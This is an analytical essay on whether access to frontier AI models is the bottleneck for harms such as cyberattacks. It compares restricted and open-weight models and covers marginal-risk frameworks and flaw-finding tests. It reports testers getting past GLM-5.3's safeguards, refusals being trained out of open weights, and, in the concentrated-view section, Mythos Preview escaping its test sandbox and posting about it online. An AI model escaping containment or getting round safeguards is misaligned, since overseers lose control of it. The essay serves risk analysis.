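# Dispersed versus concentrated dangerous AI capabilities: how to tell whether access to a frontier model is the bottleneck for a harm

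## Two views of where dangerous AI capability lies

People who study AI misuse disagree about where the danger lies. The concentrated view places it in a few frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, and in the companies that develop them. The dispersed view places it in models, software and skills that are already widely available. Much of AI policy depends on this question. Controlling who may use a frontier model can prevent a harm that depends on that model. But if an attacker can do nearly as well with something anyone can download, the control mostly inconveniences honest users.

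The argument gained a concrete case in April 2026, when the AI developer Anthropic withheld a model from general release because of its hacking ability.

### Mythos Preview, April to October 2026

Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company used a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. By Anthropic's account, the model found nearly all of the flaws without human steering and also wrote many exploits, which are working methods of using a flaw to attack a system. The exploits worried Anthropic's testers most. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that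 a main reason for the limited release was that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into building blocks and combine those into complete attacks.

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access to the model instead of selling it to everyone. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could use it to find and fix flaws in their own and open-source software. The consortium left out Anthropic's rival OpenAI, which was reportedly about six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI*. By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

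Stanislav Fort objected within two days of the April announcement. He is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, a security company that runs its own AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he reported that small, cheap models, most of them free to download, had recovered much of the analysis Anthropic had showcased, once his team gave them the relevant piece of code.

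Then the downloadable models improved. On 16 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February. Also in June, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5, by then its leading model, worldwide after Washington blocked foreign access to it. The South China Morning Post treated the episode as an opening for Chinese competitors in *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026). On 14 August Z.ai announced a successor, GLM-5.3. It held the model back from download for two weeks while selected security partners tried it, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

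In April, Anthropic wrote that advanced cyber capabilities would soon spread. On 29 September it published its tests of GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, where Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that "those models have now arrived". In one of the tests, GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview built complete exploits about equally often, a result that Kumari (2026) explained for general readers in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic kept restrictions on its own models but loosened them on 6 October, when it opened three tiers of access through which security professionals can apply to use its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer requests blocked.

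### Weights, safeguards and scaffolds

An AI model of this kind is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and has customers send requests over the internet, so it can monitor, limit or withdraw their use. The June suspension of Fable 5 was such a withdrawal. An open-weight model can be downloaded, run and modified by anyone, and nobody can recall it afterwards. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are open-weight, while the Claude models are closed.

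Frontier models have usually been closed, but the two properties are separate. Fasano and colleagues, for example, count GLM-5.3 as a frontier model although anyone can download it. Much of the concentrated view depends on frontier models staying closed, because a developer can't restrict access to a model after releasing its weights.

Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to prevent misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, running separate filters on inputs and outputs, checking customers' identities, and monitoring accounts for signs of an attack. Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, clearly illustrates the difference between a model and its safeguards. The Reuters report *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, published in The Standard, explained that Mythos 5 is a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity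 safeguards. Anthropic lets only vetted organisations use it.

The developer of a closed model runs all these measures on its own computers, but an open-weight download includes only the trained refusals, which the new owner can train away. Z.ai said it had given GLM-5.3 several layers of protection and would reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. Anthropic's testers still got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. These figures come from a competitor, but the mechanism behind them is not in dispute.

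A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up the task and checks its output. To find flaws in a large program, a scaffold might choose which files to examine, send them to the model piece by piece, and test whether each flaw the model reports is real. The same model can perform much better in a good scaffold than in a poor one, so when someone reports that "the AI" found a flaw, it is often unclear how much the model contributed.

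### The concentrated view

Anthropic's case for withholding Mythos Preview starts from the claim, made in its Glasswing announcement, that many software flaws survive for years because few people have the expertise to find and exploit them. A model that can "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at this work removes that protection, since criminals could use it too. Anthropic therefore wanted defenders to use the model first, and wanted better safeguards in place before models of that class went on general sale. Anthropic has a commercial stake in the argument because it sells access to closed models and competes with Z.ai. It set a price for using Mythos Preview after the free credits ran out, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

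*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published a year earlier, states the view more generally. It proposes treating advanced AI the way states treat the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang, when they published the paper, ran Scale AI, which sold data and testing services to AI developers and the US government. They argue that capability can be contained because it depends on computing power. They report that the amount of computation that goes into a model correlates at over 95% with its scores on standard tests. Computation needs specialised chips, which few companies make, and most of these chips sit in large datacentres. Chips are physical objects, so states can count them and stop smugglers, much as they do with enriched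 uranium.

From there they build a nonproliferation policy with three barriers between a terrorist and a dangerous model, consisting of control of the chips, protection of the weights against theft and leaks, and safeguards on publicly available models. They do not aim to keep weights from a rival superpower, since they think that level of security is implausible. They worry more about publication. Once a developer releases the weights of a model that could help build a weapon of mass destruction, the weights are "irreversibly proliferated", and they want an international ban on releasing any model with the skill of an expert virologist. They would restrict only technologies that favour the attacker and can do catastrophic damage, and would let those that favour the defender spread widely. They put engineered pathogens and attacks on power and water systems in the restricted class, because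 a pathogen copies itself faster than anyone can develop a cure and because operators of old infrastructure often cannot install repairs for years.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also describes a danger that could arise before any outsider has access to a frontier model. A developer might hand its own AI research over to AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a model designing their successors, each working at a hundred times human pace. They think that people who started such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it. Mythos Preview is a small-scale example of a problem arising inside a developer. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, which drew on Anthropic's disclosures, the model got out of the closed environment Anthropic had built for it during testing, connected to the internet and posted an account of how it had done so.

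The two claims need different evidence. The claim about misuse by outsiders is weaker if they could use a good open-weight model instead, but the existence of such a model doesn't affect whether a developer can control the systems in its own datacentres. The claims also call for different remedies. Project Glasswing kept strangers from using Mythos Preview but did not address the risks of running it at Anthropic. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other, and people who call frontier developers "the danger" do not always make clear which they mean.

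### The dispersed view

Fort sums up his view as "the moat is the system, not the model", where a moat is whatever keeps competitors out. He treats AI security work as a chain of different tasks: scanning a large program, spotting a flaw, telling real flaws from false alarms, writing a repair, and sometimes building an exploit. Models that do well on one task do badly on another, with no stable ranking, and larger models are not consistently better. The output of the whole chain depends on at least four inputs: how capable the model is, how much text it processes per dollar, how fast it runs, and how much security expertise has gone into the scaffold and the organisation around it. He argues that Anthropic maximised only model capability. A cheap model run on all the code may find more flaws than an expensive one run only on the parts that seem likely to contain them.

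Fort's main disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is over how much capability depends on computation. They hold that capability follows from computation, which a few companies own. Fort argues that computation provides only one of several inputs, and that the others can make up for a weakness in it.

Fort's company sells the alternative, and in June it claimed that its system was outperforming Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Fort acknowledges that he gave the models the faulty code directly, often with hints, and did not ask them to search a whole program or run an attack. He also grants that a model like Mythos "genuinely separates" from the rest in inventing new ways to deliver difficult exploits, but he discounts this because defenders seldom need full exploits. He may well be right about defenders, but Anthropic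 was worried about attackers, who do need exploits, and his argument does little to refute the concentrated view in their case.

Fort's own account also implies a limit to how dispersed the capability is, because he says the true bottleneck is security expertise and engineering. If he is right, dangerous capability has spread to people who already have the skill to build a good scaffold, a much smaller group than everyone who can download a model.

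Joshua Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It appeared in his security newsletter, which has paid subscriptions, about a week after GLM-5.2 came out. Saxe does not think models are interchangeable. He was alarmed that an open-weight model had, in his judgement, become good enough to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Until then, attackers had to rent that ability from a company that logged every request, and anyone who later discovered an attack could read the attacker's methods and targets in the logs. GLM-5.2 can run on eight high-end chips "in a warehouse somewhere", with its refusals trained away and nobody monitoring its use. Saxe cites users who rated it close to the best closed models of the day, though CAISI's comparison with a February model suggests a somewhat wider gap. His argument does not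 depend on the models being equal, because a slightly worse model that leaves no trace may suit a criminal better than the best model under observation.

He would therefore stop concentrating on keeping models from attackers and instead get models to defenders as fast as possible, even if some attackers benefit. A commentary in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, goes further, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it made the related argument that small security teams and open-source developers should not have to depend on a few closed providers. Z.ai makes open-weight models, so it has an obvious interest in people believing this.

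### Concentrated first, dispersed later

Many people in the debate combine the two views. They think a dangerous ability appears first in one or two closed models and then spreads. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who is now an executive at the security company Corridor, called Project Glasswing "really necessary" but expected open-weight models to catch up in finding flaws in about six months. After that, he said, every ransomware gang could find and use flaws without leaving traces for the police. The article also raises the familiar suspicion that AI companies warn about their products to advertise them.

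An outside measurement gives some reason to think the April warning was more than advertising. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building, and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. That lead would be a large advantage for a hacker, and seven months is little time for a hospital to replace its software.

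Anthropic's own position is closer to this middle one than its critics sometimes acknowledge. It wrote in April that "it will not be long" before such capabilities spread, and Fasano and colleagues describe Glasswing as a head start for defenders. On this reading, the release of GLM-5.3 means that withholding Mythos Preview can no longer do much good, but it doesn't show that the decision to withhold it was wrong. Z.ai accepted the same reasoning about a head start when it gave security partners access to GLM-5.3 two weeks before everyone else. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the release lent credibility to both sides.

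The ability that spread over the summer was roughly the one that had been exclusive in April, but by August the frontier had moved and Anthropic had Mythos 5. By Z.ai's own scores, which nobody had independently verified, GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws but well behind it at turning them into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0% on one test).

### Different harms, different answers

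Those scores suggest why the dispute is hard to settle in general terms. Even within computer security, whether access to a frontier model is the bottleneck changes from one step of an attack to the next. A romance scammer writing to fifty victims in colloquial English, one of the uses on Saxe's list, needs a fluent model that will not refuse or report him, and gains little from using the best one in the world. An attacker who has to combine several obscure flaws into one exploit may have needed Mythos Preview in April and had a free substitute by September. Someone trying to make a pathogen may be limited by laboratory skill and materials, whichever model gives the advice. Runaway automated AI research could start only where the chips and the strongest models are, which for now means inside a handful of companies.

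So each view can be correct about the harm its holders have in mind. Fort is thinking mostly of finding and repairing flaws, Saxe of criminals who want to work unobserved, and Hendrycks and colleagues of pandemics and of AI systems that no one can control. Evidence that one of these views is right about its own case is weak evidence about the other cases.

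## What it means for model access to be the bottleneck

Access to a frontier model is the bottleneck for a harm to the extent that the harm would be less likely or less severe if the attacker had to use the best available substitute instead. That difference, rather than the model's own test results, determines how much harm restricting access can prevent.

The hardest part is identifying the best available substitute. A developer may find that its new model is dangerous because it can help with an attack, but withholding the model might not help, since the attacker could instead use an older closed model with weak safeguards, an open-weight model, ordinary hacking software or a hired specialist. An open-weight model may also be a better substitute than it looks on the day of release, because users can train it further. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), Tse, Galeev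 and colleagues at Z.ai and Concordia AI therefore recommend judging such a model by the most that a well-resourced user could get it to do.

Whether model access is the bottleneck also depends on the attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, criticises safety tests for often leaving the attacker vague. He lists six attributes that testers should specify in advance: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A very good model might greatly help a science graduate working alone but add almost nothing for a state laboratory that already employs the experts. Attackers also benefit from one another's work. Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which favours well-resourced groups. But one such group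 can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else.

### Four factors in the expected harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break the expected harm from a type of attack into four factors:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

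Access to a model can change any of these factors. Easier tools may bring in people who would not otherwise have tried, and automation lets each attacker try more often. Better advice raises the chance of success, and more capable attackers can go after more valuable targets. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and estimated that the AI of 2025 raised the total risk in seven of them. No single factor explained the increases.

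These estimates are uncertain. Nine security experts supplied figures for one scenario, and for the others the team used language models prompted to answer as experts. The human experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They also compare attackers who have AI with attackers who have none, and assume that attackers with AI can fully use a model's dangerous abilities, either by getting past a closed model's safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. Their results therefore estimate the uplift from AI in general and cannot show how much of it would remain if attackers lost access to one particular model.

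### An invented attack in four steps

Most attacks consist of several steps that must all succeed, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step. Murray and colleagues call this a first-order approximation, because a real step can partly succeed and some steps help without being essential. The figures in this example are invented. Each is the chance of completing a step once the earlier steps have succeeded.

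| What the attacker uses | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0009 |
| Open-weight model | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0072 |
| Frontier model | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0486 |

Step 1 might be choosing and studying a target, and step 2 building a working exploit. No model helps with the last two steps.

The benefit of withholding the frontier model depends on how well attackers would do with the open-weight model, which they would use instead. Their chance of success per attempt would fall from 0.0486 to 0.0072, a reduction of 85%. An attacker with the frontier model is 54 times as likely to succeed as one with no AI, but using that comparison would overstate the benefit of withholding the model. With 100 attackers, five attempts each per year and damage of $1 million per success, withholding it would cut expected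 harm from $24.3 million a year to $3.6 million. Nearly all of the reduction comes from step 2, where an attacker is six times as likely to succeed with the frontier model as with the open-weight model, since the two models perform almost equally well on step 1.

If the open-weight model improves until its chance of success on step 2 is 0.5, an attack using it succeeds with probability 0.036. Denying the attacker the frontier model then removes only 26% of the risk, even though the frontier model is as dangerous as before. Halving the chance of success on step 3, for example by monitoring the victim's network better, would reduce the risk more, because it would halve the risk whichever model the attacker had.

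An attacker can also replace the frontier model with something other than AI. Suppose the open-weight model stays weak, but the attacker has a 0.4 chance of getting in with a stolen password instead of an exploit. Denying access to the frontier model then removes 41% of the risk instead of 85%. Murray and colleagues use simple rules to include such alternatives in their risk models. If an attacker can try only one route, the analyst counts the route chosen. If an attacker can try them all, the step succeeds when any of them works.

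All of these percentages depend on the other three factors staying fixed, and in practice those factors may change. Someone with the weaker model needs about seven attempts to match one attempt with the frontier model. If the weaker model is cheap and failures go unnoticed, making seven attempts may not be hard, and denying access to the frontier model then achieves much less than an 85% reduction. Denial may achieve more than that if some attackers give up when they lose the better tool. Others may switch to an open-weight model that leaves no logs, as Saxe fears, and avoid being caught for longer.

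If step 4 were instead a physical laboratory task that succeeds once in a thousand attempts whatever the model, even a perfect adviser that made the first three steps certain could not raise the whole attack's chance of success above 0.001. That chance is 0.000162 with the frontier model in the table and 0.000024 with the open-weight model. Denying access to the frontier model still removes 85% of the risk, because the physical step shrinks both figures by the same proportion. But it now prevents about one success in 7,200 attempts, compared with one in 24 before.

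So a percentage means little without the total and the damage an attack would do. For an attack that could kill millions of people, one success in 7,200 attempts may be well worth preventing. The cap also depends on models being no help with the physical step, an assumption that trials in biology set out to check.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

Policy researchers call this counterfactual "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds beyond what other models and existing technology already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a six-step procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They designed it for decisions about releasing open-weight models, but the same steps work for closed models.

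1. Identify the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already occurs without the model.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk, given the existing harm and defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, perhaps by using the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

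Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and judged six of them incomplete. The studies of phishing, computer security, disinformation and biology gave no evidence for the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues point out that this did not make the studies wrong, but it meant they could not show that open-weight models had made matters worse. These gaps also help explain why the debate had been so bad-tempered, since people had analysed different parts of the problem under different assumptions. Someone who shows that a model gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen has identified a threat, but the model may have added nothing to that threat if the same information is on Wikipedia.

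Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases of their own. One was sexual images made of real people without their consent. Photoshop had made this possible for years, but open-weight image models let people without any skill do it, for a specific victim, on a laptop or even a phone. They judged the marginal risk considerable. They thought it was too late to keep the general models out of circulation, though websites could still act against versions tailored to making such images and against the images themselves.

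In the other case, the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, Kapoor and colleagues judged in February 2024 that the marginal risk was low. Attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use AI too, and they knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open-weight model. They stated their assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 have put both assumptions in doubt. The procedure is still usable, but the low rating is now very weak evidence about the risk from 2026 models.

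A more basic objection is that if each new model is compared only with the last, many small increases in risk can add up to a level that nobody would have accepted at the start. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence on AI risks, calls this the "boiling frog" scenario. If every release raised the risk by 15% over its predecessor, ten releases would roughly quadruple it. The report proposes first setting a stable level of tolerable risk, then measuring each increase against that. Tse and colleagues also accept the objection and ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. The added risk can stay small even as models improve if society strengthens its defences fast enough.

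A related problem arises when several developers release similar models at about the same time. Suppose two companies each offer a model as good as the frontier model in the example. If one company withdraws its model, attackers switch to the other's, so each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero. If both withdrew, the risk would fall by 85%. Something like this may have happened with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. According to Zhang, it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, and other leading open-weight models did about as well. The release probably added little risk beyond what those models already posed, but the whole group may have added a good deal compared with a world in which no such model was free to download.

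It seems best to use two separate baselines. The best current substitute is the right baseline for a decision about a single model, while a fixed baseline, such as the no-AI baseline of Murray and colleagues, shows whether total risk has grown too large. Both are hard to establish. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls it unclear how much counterfactual risk open-weight models pose compared with closed ones.

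### Why the answer has a date

In the invented attack, the value of denying the frontier model fell from 85% to 26% because the substitute improved. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) offers a simple explanation for why substitutes keep improving. Hardware gets cheaper and training methods get more efficient, so the same spending on computing power produces a model with higher performance every year. In the paper's notation, *p* = *f*(*i*), where *p* is performance, *i* is investment and the function *f* rises over time.

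This has two consequences. The first, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The second, the performance effect, is that a given investment buys better performance. This benefits the largest investors too, who build new models while others catch up with their old ones. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and within two years another company claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. By 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million.

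Together, the two effects would explain why dangerous abilities that need a lot of computing power appear first with a few large developers and then spread, as Stamos expected. For any particular harm, the useful question is how long the spread takes. Researchers estimate this by measuring how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

Pilz and colleagues first assume that people can use only the models they train themselves. They then drop this assumption because, once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who can afford to run the model gains its abilities at once, without paying to train it. They also note an exception to the rule that large investors get new abilities first, because some dangerous abilities may appear in specialised models that need little computing. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation used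 to train GPT-3.

Whether the leaders keep an advantage after the others reach a given capability depends on the kind of harm. In some tasks, such as writing the romance scammer's messages, quality beyond a certain level makes little practical difference, so the leaders' advantage disappears. In a contest the advantage can persist, because the outcome depends on being better than the opponent. Pilz and colleagues suggest that defenders could use such an advantage to find software flaws before attackers do, as Project Glasswing later set out to do. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for an agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

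### Which steps cost attackers the most

To use a chain like the invented one, an analyst needs to know which real steps are hard. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), argues that the main danger of frontier AI in computer security is that it could let attackers complete, with few resources, the stages of an attack that used to demand a lot of time, money or expertise. Those stages have limited complex attacks to a few well-resourced groups.

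They first chose seven representative types of attack, drawing on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They then looked for the costly phases in each type, selected tests of whether a model could carry out those phases, and proposed combining the results into a score for how much the model lowers an attacker's costs. The phases come from a standard security-industry scheme, which runs from reconnaissance (studying the target) and weaponisation (preparing the means of attack) to what the attacker does once inside.

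To check which phases are costly, Rodriguez and colleagues examined thirteen historical attacks with very serious effects, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. Ten of Google's own attack specialists estimated what each phase would cost a Google security expert of median skill who had no AI tools. Rodriguez and colleagues called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost. Weaponisation was a bottleneck in nine attacks and averaged about 36% of the cost. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and averaged 19%. Exploitation, the phase in which the attacker breaks in, was a bottleneck in only four.

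These figures are informed guesses by a small group, and they don't measure the counterfactual. If AI made weaponisation free, an attacker who could already do all the work would save 36% of the cost and could mount about 1.6 times as many attacks on the same budget. That raises the number of attempts in the formula for expected harm. For someone who could not have prepared the attack however much they spent, the same help would raise the chance of success from nearly zero. The survey describes a competent professional, so it is a better guide to the first attacker.

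AI does not necessarily help with the steps that are hard without it. Murray and colleagues, who use a different list of steps, estimate that AI helped most with gaining entry, running malicious code and causing the final damage. Rodriguez and colleagues also found uneven results. Their test model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since overtaken, solved 40% of the tasks on avoiding detection and about 6% of those on exploiting flaws. Frontier access is the bottleneck only if a step is hard without AI, the frontier model makes it much easier, and the best substitute does not. Tse and colleagues describe a similar idea, "bottleneck capabilities", which are the ones that most directly determine whether a harm can happen at all.

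### Five diagnoses and how to test them

The main obstacle to a particular harm might be access to a frontier model, access to any capable model, the scaffold and the expertise around it, the computing budget, or some step outside AI. Evaluators can tell which it is by changing one of these and holding the others fixed. A comparison that changes the model or the scaffold is a substitution test.

If frontier access is the bottleneck, the frontier model should succeed where the best open-weight model fails, given the same scaffold, operator and budget. Testers should train away the open-weight model's refusals and fit the scaffold to it, because otherwise a failure may reflect the set-up more than the model. If the open-weight model then does about as well, frontier access is not the bottleneck. A developer shutting off a model can also provide evidence. If attacks of some type then fall and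 stay low, with no other likely cause, the attackers probably had no good substitute.

We could conclude that any capable model is enough if people with a model far outperformed people with only a search engine and ordinary software, and if it made little difference which model they had. That conclusion would be wrong if success rose steeply with the quality of the model, or if people with only the search engine and ordinary software did just as well.

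Researchers can test Fort's claim that security expertise is the true bottleneck by holding the model fixed and varying everything around it. He is right about a given task if specialists with a good scaffold and a modest model beat novices with the best available model. If a novice succeeded with a frontier model and a one-line request, that would be strong evidence against him. Even where expertise is the bottleneck now, it may not remain so, because people can publish a scaffold as easily as weights, and a strong enough model could write its own scaffold.

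Computing budgets matter when a weak model can compensate by trying again. On step 2 of the invented attack, the open-weight model succeeds one time in ten. Nine independent tries would give it a 61% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁹), slightly better than a single try with the frontier model. Computing budget is a plausible bottleneck if success keeps rising as testers add runs, but not if success levels off, which happens when the model makes the same mistake each time. Extra tries are also of limited use to an attacker who cannot tell which one worked, or whose failures alert the victim.

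Something other than AI is the bottleneck if people with the best model keep failing at the same step as people without one, and begin to succeed once they have the missing material, equipment or practical training. A clear rise in completed attempts from a better model alone would be evidence against this. Only a test of the whole process can settle the question, because a user may be unable to carry out a laboratory procedure even when the model correctly answers every written question about it.

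## Can cheap models find the software flaws a restricted model found?

The substitution test suits the search for software flaws because the main flaws Anthropic showcased in April are public, so anyone can try other models on them. A full test runs a weaker and a stronger model, each in both a plain scaffold and an elaborate one. The plain scaffold does little more than give the model some code and prompt it to find vulnerabilities.

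With all four results, the tester can see whether good engineering makes up for a weak model. If the elaborate scaffold helps the weaker model more than the stronger one, the gap between them narrows and restricting the stronger model achieves less. The gap widens if the scaffold helps the stronger model more.

Most published comparisons lack at least one of the four. Few outsiders could run Mythos Preview in April, so those without access compared their results with Anthropic's account of what the model had done. In that account, the model worked within a scaffold. Anthropic ranked files by how likely they seemed to contain flaws, ran many attempts in parallel, let the model run the program to test its ideas, and used a second pass to discard weak findings.

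### AISLE's tests on isolated code

Fort tested the models on two of Anthropic's examples. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, whose code copied data from the network into a fixed-size space without checking that it would fit. The other was the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, in which comparisons between very large numbers go wrong when the numbers wrap around. Fort gave each model the faulty function and some context, and asked once whether the function contained a vulnerability. The models could not run code or open other files.

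All eight models flagged the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Grades on the OpenBSD flaw ranged from A+ to F. GPT-OSS-120b, which uses 5.1 billion parameters at a time, explained the whole flaw and proposed essentially the correct repair. Qwen3 32B got the severity of the FreeBSD flaw exactly right but called the OpenBSD code robust. The prompt for the OpenBSD flaw told the models to consider wraparound, so even the A+ was earned with a strong hint.

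In a third exercise, Fort used a short program that looks as if it lets a user tamper with a database but actually discards the user's input. He tested more than 25 models. GPT-OSS-20b correctly identified the program as safe, as did the open-weight DeepSeek R1 in all four of its runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several other larger, more expensive models got it wrong, as did GPT-OSS-120b, which had done best on the OpenBSD flaw.

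These results support Fort's claim that the ranking of models changes from task to task. They are weak evidence that small models are better at dismissing false alarms, because the exercise used one simple program from a well-known test set that large models had almost certainly seen in training, and newer Claude models also pass it. Fort did not run Mythos Preview on any of the three tasks, so he tested only one of the four combinations, the weaker models with the search already done for them.

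### False alarms

A reader, Chase Brower, soon gave GPT-OSS-20b the FreeBSD function after its maintainers had repaired it, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran the faulty and repaired versions through six models, three times each. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right about both versions in every run.

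False alarms matter a lot when someone searches a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of which contain a real flaw, and a model finds all 10 but also wrongly flags two-thirds of the other 9,990. Only 0.15% of its roughly 6,670 alerts would be real, which is hardly better than the 0.1% someone would get by picking functions at random.

The actual false-alarm rate is probably well below two-thirds, because a repaired function still looks much like the faulty one and the prompt encouraged the models to find something. But flaws are so rare in this example that even a 1% rate would produce ten false alerts for every real one. Asking the same model again may not help much, because three of the six models were wrong about the repaired code in all three runs, and the models' most common argument relied on the same mistake about how the program stores a number.

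Mythos Preview seems to do far better on this measure, though the available figure measures something different. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports where Anthropic's search of 281 open-source projects stood in May. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidate flaws and judged 90.8% of those real. The share could be lower among the other 21,119, which had no outside review. The candidates also came from Anthropic's whole process, including its filtering. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that nobody outside the company knows the false-alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output.

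Fort concluded that the scaffold has to catch these errors. This fits his general view, but it narrows what his first experiments showed, because a cheap model that detects a flaw is useful only if something else can separate its correct reports from its false ones.

### Recognising a flaw and searching for one

The main criticism of Fort's tests was that he had already done the hardest part. Semgrep, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, tested this objection in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). Its researchers used the same two flaws and five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two that Semgrep classed as open-source, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. They asked each model eight times to find the vulnerability in the whole file, then eight times with only the faulty function.

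No model reliably found either flaw when given the whole file. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs. It named the right FreeBSD function in seven of eight runs, but only after reporting something else. Qwen named the right OpenBSD function in every run, but presented it as its main finding only once.

Narrowing the search to the function made the FreeBSD flaw much easier to find. All three closed models then identified it in every run, and Qwen did so in seven of eight. The OpenBSD flaw remained hard to identify. Opus 4.6 usually gave two of the three parts of the explanation and gave all three only once, and Gemini missed the flaw every time. These models were given no hint about wraparound, which suggests that Fort's hint had helped with this subtler flaw.

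The models Semgrep tested did badly with a simple prompt, but they might have done better with a scaffold. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* tested Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 inside an open-source coding agent. The model under test first divided the file into chunks, then separate copies of it examined one chunk each and could consult other files. Each model found the FreeBSD flaw in all three of its runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, but GPT-5.4 never did.

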